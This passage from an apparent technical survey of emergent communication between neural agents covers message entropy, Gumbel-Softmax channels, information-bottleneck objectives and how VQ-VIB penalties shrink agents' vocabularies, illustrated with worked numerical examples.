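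The exception is Guess Number with $k=8$. The floor there is zero, but the speaker still sent the informative messages described earlier, which the listener ignored. Shuffling the messages among games did no harm in that condition, but it lowered accuracy in the others, where the listener needed the messages. Accuracy fell to about one in two when the listener lacked one bit and about one in eight when it lacked three, which is the best it could do from its own bits. At $k=8$ the messages didn't affect the score, so training gave the speaker no incentive to simplify them. Whatever keeps entropy low in the other conditions seems to work through the listener.

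### Wrong labels and altered pictures

Networks that limit the information passing through them tend to resist memorising noise. Kharitonov and colleagues also tested whether a discrete channel has this effect without an explicit limit.

In one experiment, every training picture in the ten-class image game had a random label, so agents could score well only by memorising the labels. Guessing would give 10% accuracy. The experiment compared Gumbel-Softmax agents trained at temperatures of 1 and 10 with two versions that had no discrete channel. In one, the listener received the speaker's raw output, and in the other, it received that output after an ordinary softmax.

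| Channel during training | Accuracy on the random labels |
|---|---|
| Raw output | almost 100% within 150 epochs |
| Ordinary softmax | almost 100% within 150 epochs |
| Gumbel-Softmax, temperature 10 | 80% within 200 epochs |
| Gumbel-Softmax, temperature 1 | well below 20% after 200 epochs |

In a second experiment, only half of the labels were random. Every version first learned the correctly labelled half and reached about 97% accuracy on test pictures with correct labels. With more training, the two continuous versions and the temperature-10 agents began to memorise the wrong labels, and their test accuracy fell. The temperature-1 agents did not memorise them, and their test accuracy stayed high.

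A speaker that memorised every label by itself would need to send only 3.3 bits, so memorising is still possible with a discrete channel. But the channel makes it hard for the speaker and listener to share the work, because the listener can help to memorise pictures only if the messages tell them apart in detail. To check this, the researchers added one extra layer either to the speaker, just before the channel, or to the listener, just after it. They predicted that the position would matter little at high temperature and a lot at low temperature, where a bigger listener would get too little information to use its capacity. The training curves matched this prediction.

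The last test altered the pictures. The attacker knows the agents' weights and shifts each pixel by a small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the listener's error:

$$x^*=\mathrm{clip}\big(x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}),\,0,\,1\big)$$

For a given $\epsilon$, accuracy fell less at lower temperatures. Agents trained at 0.1 held up best, and better than the two versions without a discrete channel. Noise in the channel could have caused this apparent robustness by spoiling the attacker's gradient, but the results were virtually the same when the researchers replaced Gumbel-Softmax with a noiseless softmax during the attack. They did not try multi-step attacks, which are usually stronger.

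Lowering the temperature makes the channel both more discrete and noisier, so these tests don't separate the two effects on robustness. Gumbel-Softmax divides both the logits and the noise by the temperature, so the noise barely changes the blend at temperature 10 but changes it considerably at 1. Noise during training is well known to protect against memorising. The extra-layer experiment supports the bottleneck explanation, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from noise.

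### Why would agents settle near the minimum?

To test whether agents start with few messages and stop adding them once they win, Kharitonov and colleagues plotted message entropy during training. Entropy approached the minimum the task required, falling when an untrained speaker's messages had more than that and rising when they had less. In one run, it fell while accuracy held steady or improved.

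Their explanation is that two tendencies balance. The speaker keeps finding new messages, which raises entropy, but the listener has to learn what each one means, and a code with more messages is harder to agree on. In Guess Number with three bits hidden, a listener using the eight-symbol code sees each symbol in one game out of eight. If the speaker gave every number its own symbol, the listener would have to learn 256 meanings and would see each symbol in one game out of 256.

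The evidence for this is limited. The researchers analysed only runs that reached 99% training accuracy in Guess Number or 98% validation accuracy in the image game, which excluded many runs, including most of those trained with REINFORCE. Selecting successful runs guarantees that message entropy won't be much below the minimum the task requires. It could also hide codes that carry more information than necessary, if agents that try them tend to fail. For two of the training methods, the researchers also plotted one failed run per condition. Some of these had more entropy than the successful run and some had less, which is mildly reassuring. The games were also small, with at most 8 bits to send and a perfect score achievable.

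The entropy bonus in REINFORCE and the hybrid works against simple codes, so any pressure towards them had to overcome it. With REINFORCE, a larger bonus tended only weakly to raise message entropy, which generally stayed close to its lower bound.

*Mathematically Modeling the Lexicon Entropy of Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2022) proposes a rival explanation that doesn't involve the listener, in which words that happen to be used get used more. Its model, FiLex, starts with $S$ words of equal weight. In each round it draws $\beta$ words in proportion to their weights, then adds $\alpha/\beta$ to a word's weight for each time it was drawn.

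Take four words with weights of 0.25 and $\alpha=1$. If $\beta=1$, one word gains the full weight of 1, the probabilities become 0.625, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.125, and entropy drops from 2 bits to 1.55 in one round. If $\beta=4$ and the words are drawn two, one, one and zero times, the probabilities become 0.375, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125, and entropy drops only to 1.91 bits because the update is spread over three words. In a neural speaker, $\beta$ corresponds both to the number of games played between updates and to the Gumbel-Softmax temperature. The model predicts that raising either of these, or enlarging the vocabulary, will raise entropy, and that longer training and a higher learning rate will lower it.

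Boldt and Mortensen tested these five predictions in four settings: reconstructing a number, a referential game with 32 classes, steering the listener to a goal, and a dummy game that pays full reward whatever the agents do. The effect went in the predicted direction in all 20 cases, or in 15 if weak correlations are excluded. In the dummy game, entropy fell during training although there was nothing to communicate, so agents can drift towards using few words even without any difficulty in coordinating. In the reconstruction game, entropy fell at first and then rose, perhaps because further training let the speaker learn useful new words.

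Self-reinforcement could also explain the temperature effect, but it can't by itself explain why entropy stops at $8-k$ or why it rises to that level from below. Plausibly, self-reinforcement and the difficulty of coordinating both lower entropy, while the task limits how far it falls. Boldt and Mortensen also found that the effects varied greatly in size and shape across their four settings, and they warn against generalising from one game.

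### Larger vocabularies and human language

Three years later, Boldt and Mortensen (2025) examined much bigger codes in *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*. They trained Gumbel-Softmax agents on a referential game with hundreds of combinations of settings, including vocabularies of up to 30,000 symbols. They scored each resulting language by how well it prepares a small language model for human language. The model trains on 15 million symbols of agent messages, then on a limited amount of human text, and the score is its remaining error in predicting that text, so lower is better.

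In 411 runs with randomly chosen settings, higher symbol entropy and greater success at the game both went with better transfer. Their correlations with the transfer score, where lower is better, were −0.57 and −0.40. The best languages used about 1,000 of the roughly 10,000 symbols available. They beat every earlier emergent language in the comparison, and also Hindi, but remained well behind the other human languages. Hindi scored unusually badly, and its encoded text had unusually low entropy, about 7 bits against about 11 for the other human languages.

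Languages with low entropy almost always transferred poorly, but high entropy didn't guarantee good transfer. When Boldt and Mortensen searched for settings that maximised entropy alone, the resulting languages transferred well, but clearly worse than those from a search that maximised the transfer score directly.

Boldt and Mortensen present these results as corroborating entropy minimisation, and they partly do. Among languages with a given transfer score, both the emergent and the human ones tended to have close to the lowest entropy observed, whereas languages generated from fixed rules often had much more. Kharitonov and colleagues, however, claimed that entropy is low relative to what the task requires, not relative to transfer score. Entropy and task accuracy had a correlation of 0.57, but Boldt and Mortensen write that they would not call this "any strict sort of entropy minimization"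 and that settling the matter needs more work. The 2025 study also measured the entropy of single symbols, in messages that were always of maximum length, while the 2020 study measured the entropy of whole messages. The evidence therefore best supports a narrower claim, that agents which master a small game with a known minimum entropy end up near that minimum.

### How the distractors set the demand

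The minimum information a message must carry is harder to identify in a referential game, because what the listener needs depends on which distractors appear. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Expressivity of Emergent Languages is a Trade-off Between Contextual Complexity and Unpredictability*, separated two properties of the candidate set, its complexity and its unpredictability. They used 10,000 objects, each with four attributes with ten possible values, and messages of six symbols from a vocabulary of ten.

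Complexity, in their sense (not the complexity of a code in bits), is the chance that the candidates include something very similar to the target. If $N$ of the other 9,999 objects count as similar and the game has $C$ randomly drawn candidates, it is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{N}{9999}\right)^{C}$$

An object has 36 neighbours that differ from it in only one attribute. Unpredictability is the share of a target's candidates that change from one pass through the data to the next. With $C$ candidates, it equals $1-C/10{,}000$. Adding candidates therefore reduces unpredictability, but it also increases complexity.

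To measure how much a code can express, the researchers trained a speaker and listener on one game, recorded the speaker's message for every object, and taught 90% of these object-message pairs to a new listener playing another game. They tested the new listener on the remaining 10%. The last column below gives its accuracy when choosing among all 10,000 objects.

| Candidates in the original game | Chance of a one-attribute neighbour | Unpredictability | Different messages used | New listener's accuracy |
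|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 100% | 2,872 | 6% |
| 10 | 4% | 99.9% | 8,566 | 32% |
| 100 | 30% | 99% | 9,548 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 90% | 9,802 | 80% |
| 2,500 | 100% | 75% | 9,839 | 81% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 50% | 9,841 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0% | 9,857 | 78% |

Complexity has a large effect. The separate effect of unpredictability is clearest in versions of the games where each target kept the same distractors throughout training. With 100 candidates, fixing the distractors cut the new listener's accuracy from 70% to 59%. A speaker whose target always appears beside the same objects only needs to mention what distinguishes it from those objects.

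Guo and colleagues conclude that expressivity peaks at an intermediate number of candidates. The rise is beyond doubt, but the evidence for the later fall is weaker. The fall is about two points, and on target games with 1,000 to 7,500 candidates, the difference between codes from the 1,000-candidate and 10,000-candidate games had p-values from 0.05 to 0.18.

In the first row of the table, agents choosing between two candidates used nearly 3,000 messages, although Guo and colleagues argue that 40 would be enough, one for each value of each attribute. This looks like a counterexample to minimal codes, but the game rewards extra messages because the speaker sees only the target and can't know which attribute will separate it from the distractor. With 40 equally common messages, the distractor would share the target's message in 2.5% of games, and the pair would win about 98.8% of the time.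 Each further message removes a little more ambiguity, up to one message per object. The loss function also had a large influence on how many messages the agents used, since those trained with the one common in earlier work used fewer than 500 in games with up to 100 candidates.

A harder choice does not always produce a richer code. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) trained agents on photographs with nine distractors, chosen in one of four ways. The table gives averages over five runs, with standard errors for the entropy.

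| Distractors when the target shows a giraffe | Message entropy | Vocabulary used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other giraffes | 6.8 ± 0.4 | 56% | 71% |
| Other animals | 9.3 ± 1.4 | 73% | 77% |
| Any photographs | 7.8 ± 0.8 | 68% | 80% |
| Nine other kinds of thing, one of each | 7.7 ± 2.0 | 66% | 78% |

Agents developed the simplest code in the hardest game. Levy and colleagues suggest that agents who must tell giraffes apart rely on camera angle, background or the animal's size, which take few symbols to describe. That would fit Bouchacourt and Baroni's noise-image results. However, the standard errors are large, and those agents also lost more games, so their code may have had low entropy partly because it was inadequate for the game.

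Messages that carry only what training required can fail when the distractors change. In *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts*, Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah (2026) trained agents to pick out photographs among randomly drawn ones, then tested them with 99 distractors of the same kind as the target. Accuracy fell from 86% to 31% with REINFORCE and from 74% to 35% with Gumbel-Softmax. Messages of four symbols from a vocabulary of ten allow 10,000 combinations, more than enough to distinguish 100 candidates. Part of the drop must come from the pictures, since photographs of the same kind of thing are harder to tell apart under any code. When the agents could send longer messages at test time without further training, accuracy levelled off or fell.

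## How is a penalty on information built into training?

Without a penalty on information, agents that master a small game tend to send about as much information as the game requires, and the experimenter has no direct control over that amount. Adding a penalty lets the experimenter adjust it. The strength of the penalty determines how much better the listener should understand for each extra bit, and the usual way to formulate this trade-off comes from research on how human languages name things.

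### The bottleneck objective for naming

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced the information bottleneck in 1999 as a general method for compressing one variable while keeping what it reveals about another. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, applied it to words for colours. In their model, the speaker wants to share a belief. A person looking at a colour chip can't be sure of its exact shade, so the speaker's belief $b_x$ about chip $x$ spreads probability over nearby shades in a bell curve. The speaker picks a word, possibly at random. The listener knows how the speaker uses words, and on hearing one averages the beliefs that could have led to it:

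$$\hat b_m=\sum_x p(x\mid m)\,b_x$$

The best code minimises complexity plus $\beta$ times the average divergence of the speaker's belief from the listener's:

$$I(X;M)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(b_x\,\|\,\hat b_m)\big]$$

A large $\beta$ penalises misunderstanding heavily, and in the limit every meaning gets its own word. When $\beta$ is 1 or less, the words in the best code carry no information.

To see why, write $F$ for the feature that the beliefs are about, here the exact shade. With this listener, the average divergence is a difference between two mutual informations:

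$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(b_x\,\|\,\hat b_m)\big]=I(X;F)-I(M;F)$$

$I(X;F)$ is what seeing the object reveals about the feature, which no code can change, and $I(M;F)$ is what hearing the word reveals. A word can reveal something about the feature only by revealing something about the object, so $I(M;F)\le I(X;M)$. The cost of any code is therefore at least

$$\beta\,I(X;F)+(1-\beta)\,I(X;M)$$

If $\beta\le1$, the second term can't be negative, so no code has a loss below $\beta\,I(X;F)$, which is the loss when no message is sent. Each bit of message removes at most one bit of divergence, so the resulting reduction in the loss never exceeds the penalty for sending it.

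The eight rods show what happens above 1. Suppose the speaker sees them slightly blurred and gives probability 3/4 to the true length and 1/4 to the other length in its pair (1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on). Seeing a rod then gives the speaker 2.19 bits of information about its length instead of 3.

| Code | Complexity (bits) | Divergence (bits) | Cost at $\beta=0.5$ | Cost at $\beta=2$ | Cost at $\beta=10$ |
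|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 0 | 2.19 | 1.09 | 4.38 | 21.89 |
| Two words, four rods each | 1 | 1.19 | 1.59 | 3.38 | 12.89 |
| Four words, one per pair | 2 | 0.19 | 2.09 | 2.38 | 3.89 |
| Eight words | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Separating the two rods in a pair adds a whole bit to the message but removes only 0.19 bits of divergence, so for a speaker that always gives a rod the same word, it is worthwhile only when $\beta$ exceeds 5.3. A speaker that chooses partly at random can begin to separate them from $\beta=4$, by using one word more often for rod 1 and another more often for rod 2. A medium-sized vocabulary can be optimal because the speaker's vision is blurred. With perfect vision, every bit of message would remove a full bit of divergence, and the best code would jump from silence to eight words as $\beta$ passed 1.

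The objective is defined using beliefs and requires no measure of distance, so researchers have also applied it to discrete domains, most recently to family terms in *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025). It assumes an ideal listener that draws exactly the right conclusion from each word. A trained listener can fall short of this, so two neural agents may understand each other less well than their code allows.

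### Adding a task

Agents usually have a job to do besides naming things. Tucker, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, added the reward for that job to the bottleneck. The listener receives the message and takes an action $y$, and a separate decoder network uses the same message to reconstruct what the speaker saw. Together the networks maximise

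$$\lambda_U\,\mathbb{E}[U(x,y)]-\lambda_I\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(b_x\,\|\,\hat b_m)\big]-\lambda_C\,I(X;M)$$

where $U$ is the utility and the three weights set the importance of utility, informativeness and complexity. With $\lambda_U=0$ this is the naming objective again, with $\beta=\lambda_I/\lambda_C$.

Utility measures success at the current task. Informativeness measures how well the listener understands the speaker, which usually helps with the current task and can carry over to others. A listener that knows what "blue" means can avoid a blue box or find a blue cup. In the referential game with one random distractor, the agents win three games in four with either the sorted or the scrambled two-word code for the rods, and both codes carry 1 bit, so they have equal utility and complexity. Giving any weight to reconstructing the rod's length favours the sorted code.

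A task reward can also make extra bits worthwhile when the naming objective alone would not. In the same game, agents using codes with one, two, four and eight equally common words win 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and 15/16 of the time, so each extra bit raises the win rate by half as much as the one before. With $\lambda_U=1$ and $\lambda_I=0$, the best of the four codes has eight words if $\lambda_C$ is below 1/16, four words up to 1/8, two words up to 1/4, and one word above 1/4.

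Setting two of the weights to zero gives the extreme cases. Utility alone should give a code that suits one task, informativeness alone gives a full description of everything the speaker sees, and complexity alone gives silence. Multiplying all three weights by the same number doesn't change which code is best, so Tucker and colleagues usually fix $\lambda_U$ at 1. *Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication* (Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues, 2024), which applies the objective to objects in photographs, makes the weights add up to 1 instead.

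### How VQ-VIB charges for bits

Calculating $I(X;M)$ exactly requires knowing how often the speaker sends each message across all possible inputs, which is impractical when the inputs are photographs or points in a continuous space. Training also needs a quantity with a useful gradient. VQ-VIB therefore replaces the two information terms with bounds that training can compute one input at a time.

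The speaker's network turns an input $x$ into a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each dimension of the codebook's space. It samples a point $z=\mu+\sigma\epsilon$ from the normal distribution they define, where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise. Because the randomness comes from outside the network, as in Gumbel-Softmax, gradients can reach $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Finally, the speaker sends the codebook vector $e_m$ nearest to $z$.

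The codebook in the earlier example has entries at 1, 4 and 9. If the mean is 3.4, the standard deviation 0.5 and the noise −0.4, then $z=3.2$ and the speaker sends the entry at 4. The border between the entries at 1 and 4 lies at 2.5, 1.8 standard deviations below the mean. So for this input the speaker sends 4 about 96% of the time and 1 about 4%, whereas plain vector quantisation would always send 4.

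The penalty rests on two inequalities. The message depends on the input only through $z$, and rounding $z$ to a codebook entry can't add information about the input, so $I(X;M)\le I(X;Z)$. For the other inequality, choose any fixed distribution $r(z)$, and write $q(z\mid x)$ for the speaker's bell curve and $q(z)$ for the distribution of $z$ over all inputs. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z))\big]=I(X;Z)+D(q(z)\,\|\,r(z))$$

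Since a divergence can't be negative, this gives the full chain:

$$I(X;M)\;\le\;I(X;Z)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[D(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z))\big]$$

Tucker and colleagues take $r(z)$ to be a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The right-hand side then has a simple formula, summed over the dimensions of the codebook's space:

$$\tfrac12\sum_i\big(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-1-\ln\sigma_i^2\big)$$

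The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is 1.44 bits. The penalty is zero only if the speaker produces the standard bell curve for every input, in which case $z$ carries no information about the input. The penalty's slope is $\mu$ with respect to the mean and $\sigma-1/\sigma$ with respect to the standard deviation. In the example, these slopes are 3.4 and −1.5, so at each training step the penalty pulls the mean towards zero and widens the bell curve. Both changes make the speaker's choice of entry depend less on its input.

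### How loose the charge is

For a one-dimensional input with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, the penalty is ½(4 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39) = 2.32 nats, or 3.34 bits. A codebook with four entries can carry at most 2 bits, so the penalty is more than the information the message could convey.

The penalty can exceed the information in a message even after averaging over inputs. Suppose there are only two inputs, equally likely, whose messages have means of −2 and 2 and standard deviations of 0.5. The penalty is 3.34 bits for each input, but a message can carry at most 1 bit about which input produced it. Almost all of the extra 2.34 bits is $D(q(z)\,\|\,r(z))$, because the messages cluster around −2 and 2, while $r(z)$ puts most of its probability near 0.

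Agents can avoid much of this penalty without changing what they communicate. If the speaker moves the means to −0.9 and 0.9 and reduces the standard deviations to 0.4, and the codebook entries move with the means, the penalty falls to 1.30 bits. The message then selects the wrong entry about once in 80 times and still carries 0.9 bits. The penalty may therefore first rearrange the space and barely affect the vocabulary, and $\lambda_C$ is not the penalty per bit that the message carries.

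In the *Supplementary Material* (2022) to the same paper, Tucker, Levy and colleagues used the divergence to measure complexity in their navigation games. One of these games has nine possible targets, so a message can carry at most 3.17 bits about the target, but the complexity scale on their plot runs to 4.5. Because the measure is loose, values from that game are best read as upper limits.

The gap shrinks as $r(z)$ gets closer to the actual distribution of $z$, because the second inequality becomes an equality when the two match. The bound holds for any $r(z)$, including one learned during training. A standard normal distribution is a common choice because it gives a simple formula.

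### Squared error in place of understanding

The ideal listener's belief is a blend of many bell curves, which is also awkward to compute. Tucker and colleagues simplify it by having the decoder produce a single best guess, $\hat x_m$, and treating the listener's belief as a bell curve around that guess with a standard deviation of 1. The divergence between two bell curves depends on the squared distance between their centres, and no listener can do better than the ideal one, so

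$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(b_x\,\|\,\hat b_m)\big]\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat x_m\|^2+\text{constant}$$

The constant depends only on how blurred the speaker's vision is, so training can omit it and minimise the squared error of a reconstruction game.

Replacing the divergence with squared error changes which codes score best. Suppose one word covers rods 1 and 8, another covers rods 4 and 5, and the speaker sees almost perfectly. After either word the ideal listener has two possibilities left, so the divergence is 1 bit in both cases. The decoder's best estimate is 4.5 for both words, which gives a squared error of 12.25 for the first pair and 0.25 for the second. Squared error always favours grouping similar objects, whereas the exact objective does so only to the extent that the speaker might confuse them. Some of the orderly categories that VQ-VIB agents form therefore come from the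 use of squared error and not from the bottleneck itself.

Squared error also overstates the loss from silence. Suppose the speaker's blur has a standard deviation of 1, which makes the constant zero. Without a message, the decoder always outputs 4.5, and half the average squared error is 2.63 nats. The ideal listener would instead hold a broad belief covering all the rods, with a divergence of at most 0.92 nats. The rule that silence is best for $\beta\le1$ therefore doesn't hold for the trained objective. At $\beta=1$, that objective is 2.63 nats for silence but 1.32 for the sorted two-word code (0.69 for its one bit and 0.63 for its error).

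### The full loss

The quantisation terms from plain vector quantisation complete the objective, which the agents maximise:

$$\lambda_U\,\mathbb{E}[U]-\lambda_I\,\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat x_m\|^2-\lambda_C\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\|\mathrm{sg}(z)-e_m\|^2+\alpha\,\|z-\mathrm{sg}(e_m)\|^2\big]-\varepsilon$$

The commitment weight $\alpha$ is 0.25. The last term, $\varepsilon$, favours smaller vocabularies. The bottleneck alone doesn't, because synonyms don't add to complexity, so a speaker with two words for each pair of rods gets the same score as a speaker with one. The term penalises uncertainty about which entry the speaker will choose, with a weight of 0.05. The nearest-entry rule has no usable gradient, so the penalty uses a smooth approximation in which closer entries are more probable.

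The decoder always sends its gradient back to the speaker through the codebook, using the straight-through method. The listener can do the same, or the speaker can learn from the reward instead. Tucker and colleagues tried both. Even when the speaker learns from the reward, it still gets a smooth training signal from the decoder.

Researchers usually add the penalty late in training. In the colour games, the agents trained for 50 passes through the data without it, and the researchers then annealed the penalty weight $\lambda_C$, raising it by 0.01 on each of 40 further passes. The order matters because silence is an equilibrium that agents can find hard to leave. Speakers that sent plain Gumbel-Softmax symbols, with no codebook vectors, needed steps of 0.1 to cover a similar range of complexity. This tenfold difference is unsurprising because the two kinds of speaker are penalised on different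 approximations of the same quantity.

### Eight points on a line

A small example shows what a penalty on the exact number of bits would do. The speaker sees one of the eight rods perfectly and always gives the same rod the same word, and the listener answers with the average length of the rods given that word. The agents minimise the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the number of bits. The table gives this sum for five codes at five settings of $\lambda$.

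| Words | Rods per word | Bits | Squared error | $\lambda=0.1$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=2$ | $\lambda=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 15.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 4.25 | 10.25 |
| 3 | 3, 3 and 2 | 1.56 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 1.34 | 2.12 | 3.69 | 8.37 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 3.25 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 5.25 |

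The best number of words is different in every column. Using fewer words lowers the total loss when $\lambda$ exceeds the extra error divided by the bits saved. Going from eight words to four saves 1 bit and adds 0.25 of error, so the threshold is 0.25. Going from four to three saves 0.44 bits and adds 0.31 of error, so the threshold is 0.71. The threshold is 1.22 for going from three words to two, and 4 for going from two to one.

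Eight rods can form groups in 22 combinations of sizes, but only the five in the table are ever uniquely best. Some codes with five, six or seven words tie for best at exactly $\lambda=0.25$ and are not best at any other value. The code for "short" and "very long", with six rods under one word and two under the other, is never best. The best vocabulary therefore shrinks in jumps as the penalty rises smoothly.

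A speaker that can choose words at random can achieve a lower total loss under the same penalty. At $\lambda=5$, silence has a total loss of 5.25 and the two-word code has 6.25. Suppose the speaker instead blurs the border between the two words. It says "short" for rods 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities 95%, 89%, 78% and 60%, and "long" for rods 8, 7, 6 and 5 with the same probabilities. This code carries 0.37 bits and has a squared error of 2.97, which gives a total loss of 4.82. With random choice allowed, silence becomes the best option only when $\lambda$ passes about 7.3. Agents under a true complexity penalty can therefore save bits by choosing words less consistently as well as by dropping words.

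### What other limits restrict

VQ-VIB's penalty is one of several in use, and researchers often describe all of them as limits on complexity. The table gives the value, in bits, of four alternatives for five speakers that describe the rods with eight available symbols.

| What the speaker does | Information carried, $I(X;M)$ | Message entropy, $H(M)$ | Choice entropy, $H(M\mid X)$ | Divergence from uniform choice | Capacity |
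|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a different word for each rod | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Uses one word per pair | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Flips a coin between two words per pair | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Always says the same word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks any word at random | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Capacity, in the last column, is what a small vocabulary limits. It is the same for all five speakers, however much they say.

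*Variational Information Bottleneck on Vector Quantized Autoencoders* (Wu and Flierl, 2018) describes the deterministic information bottleneck, which penalises message entropy instead of complexity. This penalises synonyms and removes the reward for vagueness. The blurred two-word code has a message entropy of 1 bit, so at $\lambda=5$ its loss would be 7.97 instead of 4.82.

The divergence from uniform choice is what Tucker and colleagues charged their Gumbel-Softmax speakers. For each input, it measures how far the speaker's word probabilities are from giving all $K$ symbols the same chance, and its average works out as

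$$\log_2 K-H(M\mid X)$$

Tucker and colleagues describe this penalty as the difference between the entropy of messages overall and their entropy for a given input, but the two are equal only if the speaker uses all its symbols equally often. Otherwise the penalty is an upper bound on that difference, and sometimes a loose one. A speaker that always says the same word receives the same penalty as one with a separate word for every rod. The speaker can reduce the penalty only by choosing words more randomly, which makes it equivalent to the entropy bonus that REINFORCE speakers receive. This may explain why Gumbel-Softmax speakers often failed to learn any useful code when $\lambda_C$ was zero throughout training, but did learn when they started with a weight of 0.05 that later dropped to zero.

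Peng, Tucker and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions*, charge for choice entropy, which pushes in the opposite direction. Their speaker has no bell curve. It produces a point $h$ and picks each codebook entry with a probability proportional to $e^{-\|h-e_m\|^2}$, so its uncertainty is easy to calculate. With entries at 1, 4 and 9, a point at 3.2 leads to the entry at 4 with a probability of 98.5%. Their more general objective also includes the divergence from uniform choice, with its own weight. For a single symbol, the two charges are

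$$\lambda_H\,H(M\mid X)+\lambda_C\big(\log_2 K-H(M\mid X)\big)$$

so only the difference between the weights matters, and raising both by the same amount does nothing.

Choice entropy, $H(M\mid X)$, is neither an upper nor a lower bound on information. It is zero whenever the input determines the speaker's word, whether the speaker uses eight words or one. Since $I(X;M)=H(M)-H(M\mid X)$, lowering it while the message entropy $H(M)$ stays the same increases the information carried. Nevertheless, when Peng and colleagues increased the penalty on choice entropy in experiments with pictures of clothing, the speaker used fewer and fewer codebook entries until only one remained. When they increased the Gaussian penalty on VQ-VIB, the speaker kept using many entries but chose them less predictably, as the noise in its code would suggest.

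The geometry of the codebook probably accounts for the shrinking vocabulary. If two entries are 0.5 apart, a speaker whose point sits exactly on one still sends the other 44% of the time, so the choice has almost a full bit of entropy. Fine distinctions between crowded entries therefore incur a large penalty, which the speaker can avoid by spreading the entries out or giving some up. Reconstruction and the quantisation terms may make spreading harder, but Peng and colleagues don't isolate the cause of the shrinkage.

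Channel noise acts after the speaker has chosen a message. Suppose there are eight symbols, and the channel replaces one message in ten with one of the other seven at random. The listener can then receive at most 2.25 bits per message, but the speaker can still send 3, so noise limits what arrives without requiring a simpler code. If the messages are codebook vectors and the channel adds bell-curve noise of a fixed size, agents can also avoid the limit by moving the vectors further apart. VQ-VIB prevents this by pulling every mean towards zero.

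Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization*, put a price on capacity itself. Their speaker has a pool of quantisers, each of which produces $G$ symbols from its own codebook of $L$ entries, and it selects a quantiser for each input. The loss includes a charge proportional to

$$G\ln L$$

which is the most information, in nats, that a message from that quantiser can carry. One symbol from eight costs 2.08 nats (3 bits), and two symbols from sixteen cost 5.55 nats (8 bits). The pool sometimes includes an option to skip quantisation, which the researchers price as if it had a codebook of a billion entries, at 20.7 nats. The formula comes from their theoretical limit on how much worse a network does on new inputs than on its training data, which grows with $G\ln L$. Charging each input separately lets the speaker keep a large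 codebook for complicated inputs and use a small one for the rest.

The penalty slightly understates how much information a message can carry, because the choice of quantiser is itself informative. With two separate codebooks of four entries each, every single-symbol message is counted as 2 bits, but the listener can receive any of eight different vectors, which can convey 3 bits. The penalty also doesn't depend on how the speaker uses its chosen codebook. A speaker that always sends the same one of 512 entries is penalised as much as one that uses all 512, and can reduce the penalty only by switching to a smaller quantiser.

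## How does the vocabulary change as the penalty tightens, and does it come to resemble human naming?

In the example with eight rods, raising the penalty per bit shrank the best vocabulary from eight words to one, in jumps. That was a calculation about ideal codes, whereas trained agents have to learn their codes under a looser penalty. A smaller vocabulary also need not divide up the world as people do. Tucker and colleagues tested VQ-VIB first in a navigation task with no human vocabulary to imitate, then in a colour game with 110 human vocabularies.

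### Fewer words, larger regions

In the navigation task, the speaker sees the exact location of a target on a flat map. The listener can move but can't see the target. The speaker sends one message at the start, which the listener can consult for the rest of the episode, and both agents lose reward in proportion to the listener's distance from the target. In the best strategy, the speaker says where to go and the listener heads straight there. In one version of the task, the target is one of nine fixed points and the codebook has nine entries. In the other, the target is one of two randomly placed landmarks and the codebook has 100 entries.

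The researchers kept the weights on utility and informativeness at 1 and gradually raised the complexity weight, using five random starting points. As this weight rose, the speakers used fewer codebook entries, although the networks, codebook and map stayed the same. On the open map, each remaining entry covered a larger region, and the listener stopped at fewer different places. Entries close together in the codebook stood for places close together on the map, which is roughly what a squared-error reconstruction penalty should produce.

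Three other kinds of speaker, trained under the same kind of penalties, serve as comparisons for VQ-VIB. A one-hot speaker sends symbols that are all equally far apart. A prototype speaker converts each symbol into a learned vector. A continuous speaker can send any vector, so its performance serves as a ceiling. VQ-VIB earned more reward than the one-hot and prototype speakers at every level of complexity. Enlarging the codebook from 9 entries to 100 brought VQ-VIB close to the continuous speaker but helped the one-hot and prototype speakers much less.

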